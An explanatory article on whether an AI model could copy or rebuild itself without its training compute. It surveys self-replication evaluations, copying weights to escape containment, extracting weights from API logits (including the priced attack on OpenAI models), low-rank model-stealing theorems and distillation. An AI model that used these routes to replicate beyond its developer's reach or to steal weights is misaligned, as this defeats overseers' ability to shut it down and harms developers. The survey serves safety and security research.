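# Whether an AI Model Can Copy or Rebuild Itself Without Its Training Compute

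## What copying and rebuilding would each require

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large file of numbers. Producing the file takes a data center months, but running it takes far less equipment. AI safety researchers therefore ask whether a model, or a person acting for it, could do without that data center by taking a copy of the file or, if the file is out of reach, by building something that does the same job. The answer matters for containment, because a developer can switch off its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's. It also matters for laws that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them.

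In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied whether a machine could reproduce itself. Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and he designed a machine on paper that could do the same, although intuition suggests that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. One part of his machine builds whatever a set of instructions describes, and another part duplicates the instructions without acting on them. A controller runs the builder, then the duplicator, and places the new copy of the instructions inside the new machine. If the instructions describe all three parts, the machine reproduces itself. The duplicator copies the instructions without interpreting them, and a model's file can likewise be copied without anyone understanding the trillion numbers in it. Producing those numbers again without the file is much harder.

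METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the modern version of the question its name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). A system has this ability to the extent that it can, on its own, make money, use the money to get computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escape from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after someone had leaked or stolen the weights.

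### Weights, harness and instructions

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can run the model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, a computer combines the weights with the tokens so far in a long series of multiplications and additions, which gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process without changing the weights.

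On its own, a model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) describes the loop in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. The model reads its input text and outputs a request to use a tool, and the harness executes the request and returns the result as more text. The instructions are also text, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the files that OpenClaw inserts on every turn, including operating rules, a persona, notes on tools and a long-term memory.

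The parts of an agent differ greatly in size. The instructions and memory may fill only a few pages, and the harness is an ordinary program, but the weights of a leading model take up about a terabyte. The parts are also often stored in different places. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of an API model stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders use the model by sending it text and getting text back. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept their memories in files on one machine and used a model through an API.

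### The cost of making weights and the cost of running them

The usual unit for both costs is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Training compute is the total that goes into producing the weights, and inference compute is what a finished model uses to produce output. Two rules of thumb, which go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give rough figures for each. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in training:

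- running the model takes about 2 × N FLOP per token;
- training it takes about 6 × N × D FLOP in all.

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In training, the computer does the same forward pass to predict each token of the training text. It then compares the prediction with the real token and works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that this backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes two sets of quantities, one for the weights and one for the intermediate results, and each takes about as much work as a forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, which brings the total to six for each token.

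Most large models today are "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) explains that, for these models, N in the training rule is the number of parameters active for each token. The file size still depends on the total number of parameters.

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. If 50 billion of those parameters are active for any one token and the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, training took 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating each token of output takes 2 × (5 × 10^10) = 10^11 FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as generating about 90 trillion tokens.

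That last figure is simply three times the number of training tokens, whatever the size of the model, because N cancels out. Per token, training costs only three times as much as running. The gulf comes from the number of tokens: the training run went through 30 trillion of them, while a long answer has perhaps a thousand and costs one ninety-billionth of the training run. Put another way, if a data center took 90 days to train the example model, the same rate of arithmetic would afterwards yield a trillion tokens a day. (Real hardware generates text less efficiently than it trains, so the true yield would be lower.)

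Existing open-weight models are close to the example model in size and training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 1.6 trillion parameters for its larger model, 49 billion of them active, and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One byte per parameter is a convention, and the newer *Kimi K3* uses about half that. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but stores its weights in a 4-bit format, so its file need not be much larger than the example model's.

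Both rules are simplifications, but they are good enough for comparing routes that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. They ignore attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* puts attention at typically less than 10% of the total compute for the models of its day. In the plain design that Kaplan and colleagues studied, however, attention to earlier text doubles the compute for a token once the text is twelve times as long as the model is wide. A model with a width of 7,000 reaches that point at 84,000 tokens, and current models accept a million. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for text length. The training rule as applied here also covers only the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning,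 in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the successful attempts. By the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each token of an attempt takes one forward pass to generate, another to check against a reference model, and the usual 6 × N to learn from, for a total of 10 × N.

### Five routes to a working model

**Copying the weights** requires access to the file, a terabyte of storage, and hardware that can run the model, but no training compute. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines copying an agent as transferring its weights, harness and prompts together. An API model normally has no access to its own weights, because they sit on a server and the harness only exchanges text with that server. In the paper's tests, API models from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had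 to install the weights of a different, open-weight model.

A copied harness alone is not a copy in the sense that matters for containment. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines self-replication as creating a running copy that has the same functionality and survives if the original stops. For this reason, the researchers mainly used open-weight models. Two harnesses that query the same API model, even from different continents, both stop working if the developer shuts down that service.

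**Inferring the weights from outputs** means sending the model chosen inputs through its API, recording the outputs, and solving for weights that would have produced them. This requires no training text or training run, but it does require a method that works for that kind of network, enough queries, and sufficiently detailed outputs (full logits contain far more information than a single word). The developer supplies the inference compute for each query.

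**Training a substitute on outputs**, or distillation, teaches a student model to produce what the teacher produced, without recovering the teacher's weights. If the example model teaches a student of its own size, each token takes 2 × N FLOP to generate and 6 × N to learn from, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP in total. An illustrative hundred billion tokens would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half a percent of the original training run. The student usually starts as a finished open-weight model, so this figure leaves out the compute somebody else already spent training it. A student that started from random weights would have to learn language from the teacher's outputs, and could need vastly more of them.

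**Training again from scratch**, without the file or the outputs, takes the full 9 × 10^24 FLOP unless methods have improved in the meantime. It also requires the training text and the recipe, which most developers of leading models keep secret. Some developers publish much of this material. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six "fully open" models, four of which were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. By the 6 × N × D rule, training the 32-billion-parameter model among them took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the compute for the example model.

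**Running the same instructions and memory on another model** needs the fewest resources. It takes the text files, a harness, and any sufficiently able model, whether downloaded or behind an API. It is less clear what carries over to the new model. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) kept the harness fixed and changed the model partway through series of linked tasks, such as a string of purchases that had to fit together. The new model received the old one's complete history, including its reasoning. In the shopping tasks, a model with 4 billion parameters scored nearly 50 percentage points below one with 27 billion when each worked from its own history. The smaller model gained about 35 points when it worked from the larger model's history.

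Part of the gain came from inheriting correct earlier purchases, but a weaker pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. The stronger model also did worse after taking over the weaker one's history. The small model picked up habits too, such as mentioning the budget and verifying its work more often. Choi and colleagues counted these behaviors over short series of tasks, and they do not take the shifts as proof that the habits caused the change in scores. Still, a memory file carries more than facts, though it does not carry the model itself, and the small model generally remained the weaker of the two.

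### Four grades of sameness

Whether any of these routes "rebuilds" a model depends on how similar the result has to be to the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out a scale of similarity for image classifiers that also applies to language models.

The strictest standard is identical weights, meaning that every number is the same. Comparing outputs cannot establish this. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving all those coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections. Every model therefore has many possible sets of weights that no test of inputs and outputs can tell apart.

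The next standard is identical behavior on every input, including inputs no user would type. Any recovered member of the family meets it, and is as good as the original file for almost every purpose.

A copy has high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original on most inputs of a chosen kind. Fidelity is the probability that the two agree on an input drawn at random from, for instance, ordinary customer requests. A copy can therefore have high fidelity on customer requests and low fidelity on chess problems. Classifiers agree when they give the same label, but for language models one must choose whether to compare single tokens, probabilities or whole answers, and the measured fidelity depends on that choice.

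Tests of equal skill compare a model's outputs with correct answers, not with the original's outputs. Suppose a model and its substitute each get 90% of exam questions right. If they fail on different questions, they agree on only 80%. A faithful copy would also have to reproduce the original's mistakes, which equal skill doesn't require. *K2-Horizon* reports near-equal skill in two models without a shared file. A mixture-of-experts model matched the 32-billion-parameter model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, after training on the same data with a seventh of the active parameters. The scores don't show how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

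| Route | New training compute, example model | Closest grade within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | None | Identical weights |
| Infer the weights from outputs | None | Identical behavior, where a method exists |
| Train a substitute on outputs | 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token of lessons | Some degree of fidelity; equal skill on the tasks the lessons cover |
| Train again from scratch | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Equal skill; identical weights only in an exact rerun |
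| Same instructions and memory, another model | None | Whatever skill the other model has |

Running the same training again would normally produce different weights, because training begins from random numbers and goes through the text in a shuffled order. To get the same weights, a developer would need the same starting numbers, text order, code and rounding at every step. *DeepSeek-V4* describes low-level routines written to make results reproducible to the last bit.

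A model that has lost both its file and its data center cannot recover identical weights from outputs alone. Whether it could recover identical behavior is a mathematical question about what can be inferred from outputs. How closely a rebuilt model matches the original is a matter of degree and depends on how many of the original's outputs someone saved. Equal skill is the easiest to achieve and may require no rebuilding, since the model could download an open-weight model of the same ability if one exists.

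The four grades do not account for the ambiguity of "itself." In *This Is So Claude!* (2026), the philosopher Michele Loi reports a list by Douglas and colleagues of six things that an AI "self" could be: the weights, a single running instance, the collective of instances, the lineage of successive models, the character, or the whole system of model and surroundings. Copying the file preserves the weights, and giving another model the same memory preserves part of the surrounding system. According to Loi, character is tied to neither, since two different models can show the same character and a single model's character can change while its file stays the same.

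## Theorems and experiments on recovering weights from outputs

### Could a model write out its own weights?

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) tried to build a neural network that does the same with its weights. The network cannot have one output for every weight, because even a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs has 1,000 weights. Instead, it takes the position of one weight as input and outputs an estimate of that weight's value. Running it on every position gives a full copy.

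Chang and Lipson's network had 20,100 weights. Training it was awkward because every adjustment to the weights also changed the values it was supposed to output. Ordinary training only cut the average error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040. Chang and Lipson reduced it to 0.0065 by alternating training with a step they called regeneration, which overwrites the weights with the network's own estimates. Regeneration alone quickly sets all the weights to zero, producing a network that copies itself perfectly but is useless. Even the best version copied itself only approximately. It also relied on a fixed table of about 2 million random numbers, between the input and the first hidden layer, which it did not have to reproduce.

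Chang and Lipson also trained a second network both to output its own weights and to recognize handwritten digits. It got 90.4% of the digits right, compared with 96.3% for an identical network trained only to recognize digits. Its copying got worse as training went on because the training procedure favored digit recognition over copying.

A language model has less information about its own weights than these small networks do. The computer uses the weights to calculate every token, but the text that the model reads does not contain them. Its training text could not contain them either, since they were still changing. If a user asked for weight number 5 billion, the model would produce a plausible number. A harness could give the model access to the weight file, but the model would then be copying the weights rather than recalling them. The amount of writing is not the problem, because at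 one token per weight, the trillion-parameter example model from the previous section would write a trillion tokens, using about 1% of its training compute.

Whether a model could be trained to memorize its own file depends partly on how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them, and the improvement in its predictions shows how many bits it has stored. The amount stored rose with the size of the dataset and leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

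Files usually store each parameter in 8 or 16 bits. The example model has a trillion parameters and a file of 8 trillion bits. If the estimate holds for this model, it could memorize 3.6 trillion bits, which is less than half of its own file, even if it memorized nothing else. That is a long extrapolation, since the example model is 50,000 times larger than the largest model in the experiment.

Compression weakens the argument considerably. Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have compressed models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter while keeping much of their usefulness, and a file of that size would fit within the measured capacity. Their own measurements also suggest that model files are much larger than they need to be, since going from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The 3.6 figure is not an upper limit either, because the experiment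 measured what training managed to store, not the most that a network could store. It also depends on the set-up, as *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. Finally, the limit applies to arbitrary data, and a network's own weights are not arbitrary data. The all-zero network, for example, reproduces its weights without memorizing anything.

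The counting argument therefore makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that a useful model could memorize its own full-precision weights in addition to everything else it has learned. Lack of access seems to be the more important obstacle, because developers do not train models on their own finished weights, and doing so would change those weights.

### What an outsider can recover from a small network

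An outsider who can choose the inputs and see the outputs is in a better position to recover the weights, at least with small networks. Suppose a network has one input, x, and computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). The "max" function is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An outsider who tries many values of x will find that the output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises in a straight line with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of 4 to 2, and the slope gives the product of 3 and 2. The outsider can't find the 3 and the 2 separately from any number of outputs, because 6 × max(0, x − 2) is the same function.

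This is one of the symmetries mentioned earlier, along with reordering the units. Attention also has symmetries, because an attention head compares tokens using the product of two weight matrices, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. Recovery can therefore succeed only up to symmetries, which is enough for a working copy.

A larger ReLU network has many bends, one wherever some unit switches on or off, and the change in slope at each bend gives information about that unit's weights. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this to recover a 100,000-parameter network that recognizes digits. The attack took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 3 parts in 100 million on any input. A bend shows the direction of a unit's weights but not the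 side on which the unit is active, so the attack had to search for the right combination of signs, which took exponential time. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced that search with a polynomial-time method and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

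Both methods use precise numerical outputs, but some later methods use only predicted labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes recovering networks with up to 100,000 parameters by finding inputs at which the label changes. The label-only method in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) produced copies of networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units that agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Such agreement is weaker evidence than recovered weights because, as *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out, a copy can match a classifier on a test set without having its weights. Several stages of the extraction in that paper also required access to gradients and hidden values, which labels do not reveal.

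### Why logits reveal the final layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons the ReLU methods do not work on commercial language models. The models accept only whole tokens, so an attacker cannot change an input slightly to look for a bend. They use smoother functions than ReLU. They contain attention, normalization and other parts that the methods could not handle. They are far larger, and their outputs are rounded. Carlini and colleagues therefore started from the output end of the network instead, where the calculation is simple.

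By the last step, the model has turned the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. Its length, the hidden dimension, is typically a few thousand. The final layer is a table of weights, the projection matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more. To get a token's logit, the computer multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the results. In short:

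logits = projection matrix × hidden vector

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the four rows of its projection matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give the following:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Logits (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 |

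For prompt A, the fourth logit is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Someone who sees only the last column can notice that C equals A minus B. A fourth prompt would give another mixture of A and B, because every logit vector is built from two hidden numbers. Although each response has four logits, the responses all lie in a two-dimensional plane, so an outsider can find the hidden dimension without seeing any weights.

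The same holds for full-size models. If an outsider collects the logits for many prompts in a table, the number of independent rows (the table's rank) cannot exceed the hidden dimension and in practice almost always equals it. Carlini and colleagues queried an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 and found that the number of independent directions grew with each query up to 2,048 and then stopped. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, but for five of six open models, Carlini and colleagues were off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 instead of 768, and the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

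The outsider can also recover the projection matrix from the table of logits, up to a symmetry. In the toy example, the outsider can use the logits of A and B as the two columns of a substitute matrix. This matrix reproduces all the logits if prompt A has the hidden vector (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, −1). The substitute is the true matrix multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix that the outsider can't determine from logits alone. Carlini and colleagues suggest that rounding might in principle make it possible to identify the true matrix. Developers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, and very few of the possible matrices would consist entirely of allowed values. Finding one is hard in general, though perhaps not in every case.

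### The extraction from OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs did not return complete logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the two features together were enough to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the method on five models available in January 2024. Recovering the final layer cost $4 in queries for *ada* and $12 for *babbage*. The recovered weights matched the real ones almost exactly after allowing for the symmetry. The hidden dimensions were 1,024 for *ada* and 2,048 for *babbage*, which OpenAI had never confirmed before.

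For two versions of GPT-3.5, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering only the hidden dimension, at a cost of $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full final layers would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it.

Carlini and colleagues recovered no weights below the final layer and saw no obvious way to do so, because the steps before it are not linear. If the example model were 7,000 numbers wide and had a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, its final layer would contain 0.9 billion weights, less than a thousandth of the total. Knowing them would not let anyone run the model, since the other layers produce the hidden vector that the final layer needs as input.

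Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Among other measures, the paper recommends preventing users from combining score adjustments and log-probabilities in the same query, since the method is ten times cheaper with both. It would have cost even less with an option that OpenAI had already withdrawn, which showed log-probabilities for prompt tokens.

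Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, found that the order of the tokens by probability is enough to approximate the final layer, even without the probabilities themselves. An API can prevent this by returning only a short enough list of top tokens. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) instead proposes changing the logits slightly so that the dimension count fails.

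### Learning the outputs without the weights

Some theorists leave the weights aside and look for any program that produces text with nearly the same probabilities as the original model. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024), the learner sends the beginning of a text and gets back a random continuation, much as an ordinary user does. The model's probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible beginning and a column for every possible continuation, where each cell gives the probability of that continuation after that beginning. Liu and Moitra assume that this table has a limited rank, S, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of S particular rows. They prove that the learner can then build a close imitation using queries and computation that grow only polynomially with S, vocabulary size, text length and the desired accuracy.

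The learner looks for S beginnings whose rows can represent all the others. It then works out how adding one more token to each turns it into a new mixture of such beginnings. The imitation can then write text by tracking only the current mixture. Small errors would multiply from token to token, so the algorithm corrects the mixture at every step by solving an optimization problem.

The theorem covers hidden Markov models, an older and much simpler kind of language model, and doesn't establish that a modern model's table has a manageable rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found more promising structure by filling the table with logits instead of probabilities. The row for a beginning then lists the next-token logits after that beginning plus each of many possible further stretches of text. The toy derivation above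 guarantees a low rank only when there is no further text, but in experiments on a wide range of models, the tables with longer rows were also close to low-rank. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that an efficient algorithm can produce a close imitation of a model if the model's logit table is close enough to low rank and the learner can get full logits for any text it submits. They call this the first end-to-end guarantee of its kind for a plausible description of modern language models.

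The theorem requires the error of the low-rank approximation to fall as a large power of the rank. In measurements on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the error fell only as the 0.1 power of the rank. If that trend continues, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10 billion times. A simplified version of the algorithm was also run on an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The resulting imitation had a rank of 4,000 and wrote a recognizable story about an upset young bear that "still soundly looked down the newspaper."

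Both theorems also require a teacher model that can still be queried. Golowich and colleagues note that even a model with a logit rank of 2 can contain patterns that no known efficient method can learn from random samples of its text. Choosing the queries avoids this problem. But a model that has already lost its weights can't be queried, and would have only whatever outputs somebody had saved. The guarantees would help someone who prepared while the original was still running.

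### From one transformer block to a frontier model

In 2026, researchers began to recover weights from inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single attention head, which computes a weighted average over the tokens in its input. If the input has only one token, that token gets all the weight and the output reveals its value. With two tokens of known value, the output lies between the two values, and its position shows how the head divided its attention. Each measurement gives one linear equation for the unknown weights. Recovering a head d numbers wide takes about d² queries, or 49 million for a width of 7,000.

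Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that the weights of multiple heads cannot always be recovered. For example, if two heads attend to the same tokens in every input, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions. This matters little to someone who wants a working copy, and *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to construct a multi-head transformer that computes the same function as the original.

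*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026), from December, is the most complete result so far. It used a few hundred thousand queries to recover an entire block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. The block had about a million parameters and contained attention with eight heads, a feed-forward network and two normalization steps. On new inputs, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1% when the block ran in the coarse 16-bit arithmetic common in practice, and by almost nothing at high precision.

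This removes some of the obstacles that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2024, at least in the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues handle attention, normalization and rounded outputs. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues conclude in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2026) that replacing ReLU with smooth functions does not effectively protect a network either. The research is moving fast. All the earlier results on attention and feed-forward blocks that Zheng and colleagues compare with their own also date from 2026, and they state that AI contributed substantially to their paper.

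Zheng and colleagues still assume access very different from what an API offers. They assume an outsider who knows the architecture, feeds the block arbitrary lists of numbers instead of tokens, and sees the block's complete output vector. In a real model, every block after the first gets its inputs from the block before it, and its outputs go into the next one. Zheng and colleagues cite a concurrent method by Lin and colleagues that recovers several layers, but it has worked only on small synthetic models, with all the final internal vectors visible and arithmetic far more precise than any commercial model uses. A frontier model is also about a million times larger than the block Zheng and colleagues recovered.

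The number of queries needed would not by itself rule out recovering all of a model's weights. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, so 8 trillion bits of weights would need at least half a trillion tokens of output. Generating them would take about half a percent of the example model's training compute. Real text is predictable and carries far fewer bits per token, so the true number would be much higher. Full logits would reduce the minimum to about 70 million responses, because each response reflects 7,000 hidden numbers of perhaps 16 bits each. No known method can turn those responses into weights, so the practical way to reproduce a frontier model's behavior from its outputs is to train another model on them.

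## Training experiments: how much skill passes through outputs

Published distillation experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much skill passes from teacher to student. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the students' ability before training.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the oldest method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. The student produces its own probabilities for the next token, and training lowers this quantity, the loss:

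loss = −τ² × Σ p_T(j) × log p_S(j)

Here p_T(j) and p_S(j) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The temperature τ divides all the logits before they are converted into probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more influence on the student. Those tokens can be informative, since the teacher's probabilities show that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. The method requires the teacher's logits at every position and a student that splits text into the same tokens.

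Fine-tuning on the teacher's text requires only the text. The student reads a question, and training raises the probability it gives to each token of the teacher's answer:

loss = −log p_S(answer | question)

This is the ordinary language-model training objective, applied to text the teacher wrote. In the example, the student would usually see only "Canberra" and would need many repetitions to learn that the teacher gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.08. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026), most work on distilling reasoning uses this method anyway because proprietary models often do not reveal their logits and models from different families split text into different tokens.

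Both methods train the student on text that it did not write. In use, however, the student has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that none of its lessons covered. On-policy distillation therefore has the student write the attempts while the teacher grades each token. The grades come from the log-probabilities that the teacher gives to the student's tokens, as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the "reverse KL divergence" as the loss at each token:

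loss = Σ p_S(j) × log(p_S(j) / p_T(j))

The student's probabilities now weight the sum, so the penalty is largest when the student favors tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. In practice, training can use just the token that the student wrote instead of computing the whole sum. If the student gave Sydney a probability of 0.50 and wrote it, and the teacher gave it 0.08, the penalty for that token would be log(0.50 / 0.08), or about 1.8.

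On-policy distillation needs a teacher that returns probabilities for text the student generated. The option that OpenAI withdrew, which returned log-probabilities for prompt tokens, would have provided them. With an API that returns only text, the student can only be fine-tuned on that text.

### A scaling law for students that start from nothing

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the largest controlled study of the probability-matching method. Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The researchers measured how well each student predicted real text using cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token that actually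 came next. Lower values are better.

For ordinary training, the cross-entropy L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens follows a known pattern:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. For a student, Busbridge and colleagues found a similar formula:

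L_S = L_T + F × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, and the second term is the student's shortfall, which shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. F depends on L_T and on the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training. The formula matched the measured results to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it.

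In the formula, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training produce equally good students if they predict text equally well. A better teacher helps only up to a point. Beyond it, the teacher's probabilities become so hard for the student to match that the student ends up worse than with a weaker teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, of which a difference in size is only one case.

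With unlimited parameters and tokens, the shortfall disappears and the student reaches L_T. A model with the same resources and ordinary training would reach E, which is lower. Ordinary training therefore always catches up with distillation eventually, and the compute needed to catch up grows with the size of the student. (Some students in the experiments predicted text better than their teachers, which the formula cannot reproduce because the shortfall is always positive.) Busbridge and colleagues also found that if a teacher has to be trained for just one student, spending the whole budget on ordinary training gives a better model every time.

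A model that has lost its data center would be in the favorable position, since the teacher has already been trained. But the law describes students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for billions of tokens. An outsider with a text-only API gets much less information from the teacher.

### The dispute over imitation

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens from conversations that users had posted online and other public ChatGPT answers. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.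 But the imitation models did no better than their base models on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, and adding more conversations did not help.

The imitators had mostly learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. A second answer from ChatGPT itself contained a list only slightly more often than that. Asked how two reinforcement learning methods differ, one imitator gave an overview and a list of differences, just as ChatGPT did, but got the substance completely wrong.

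Imitation worked better in a narrower experiment in the same paper. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 on the test before any imitation, 15 after training on the broad set of conversations, and 27 after training on the targeted questions. ChatGPT scored 31. Skill could therefore pass through text, but only on the kind of task the training examples covered. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better base model or an enormous and far more varied set of examples.

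Two papers from early 2025 appear to contradict them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1, a DeepSeek model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The researchers assembled about 800,000 training examples. Some 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, chosen by sampling several attempts at each problem and keeping the correct ones. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on these examples without using reinforcement learning on them. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

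In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve 59,000 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already answer, and chose a varied set from the rest, favoring long solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The table compares the resulting model with others of the same size and family on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

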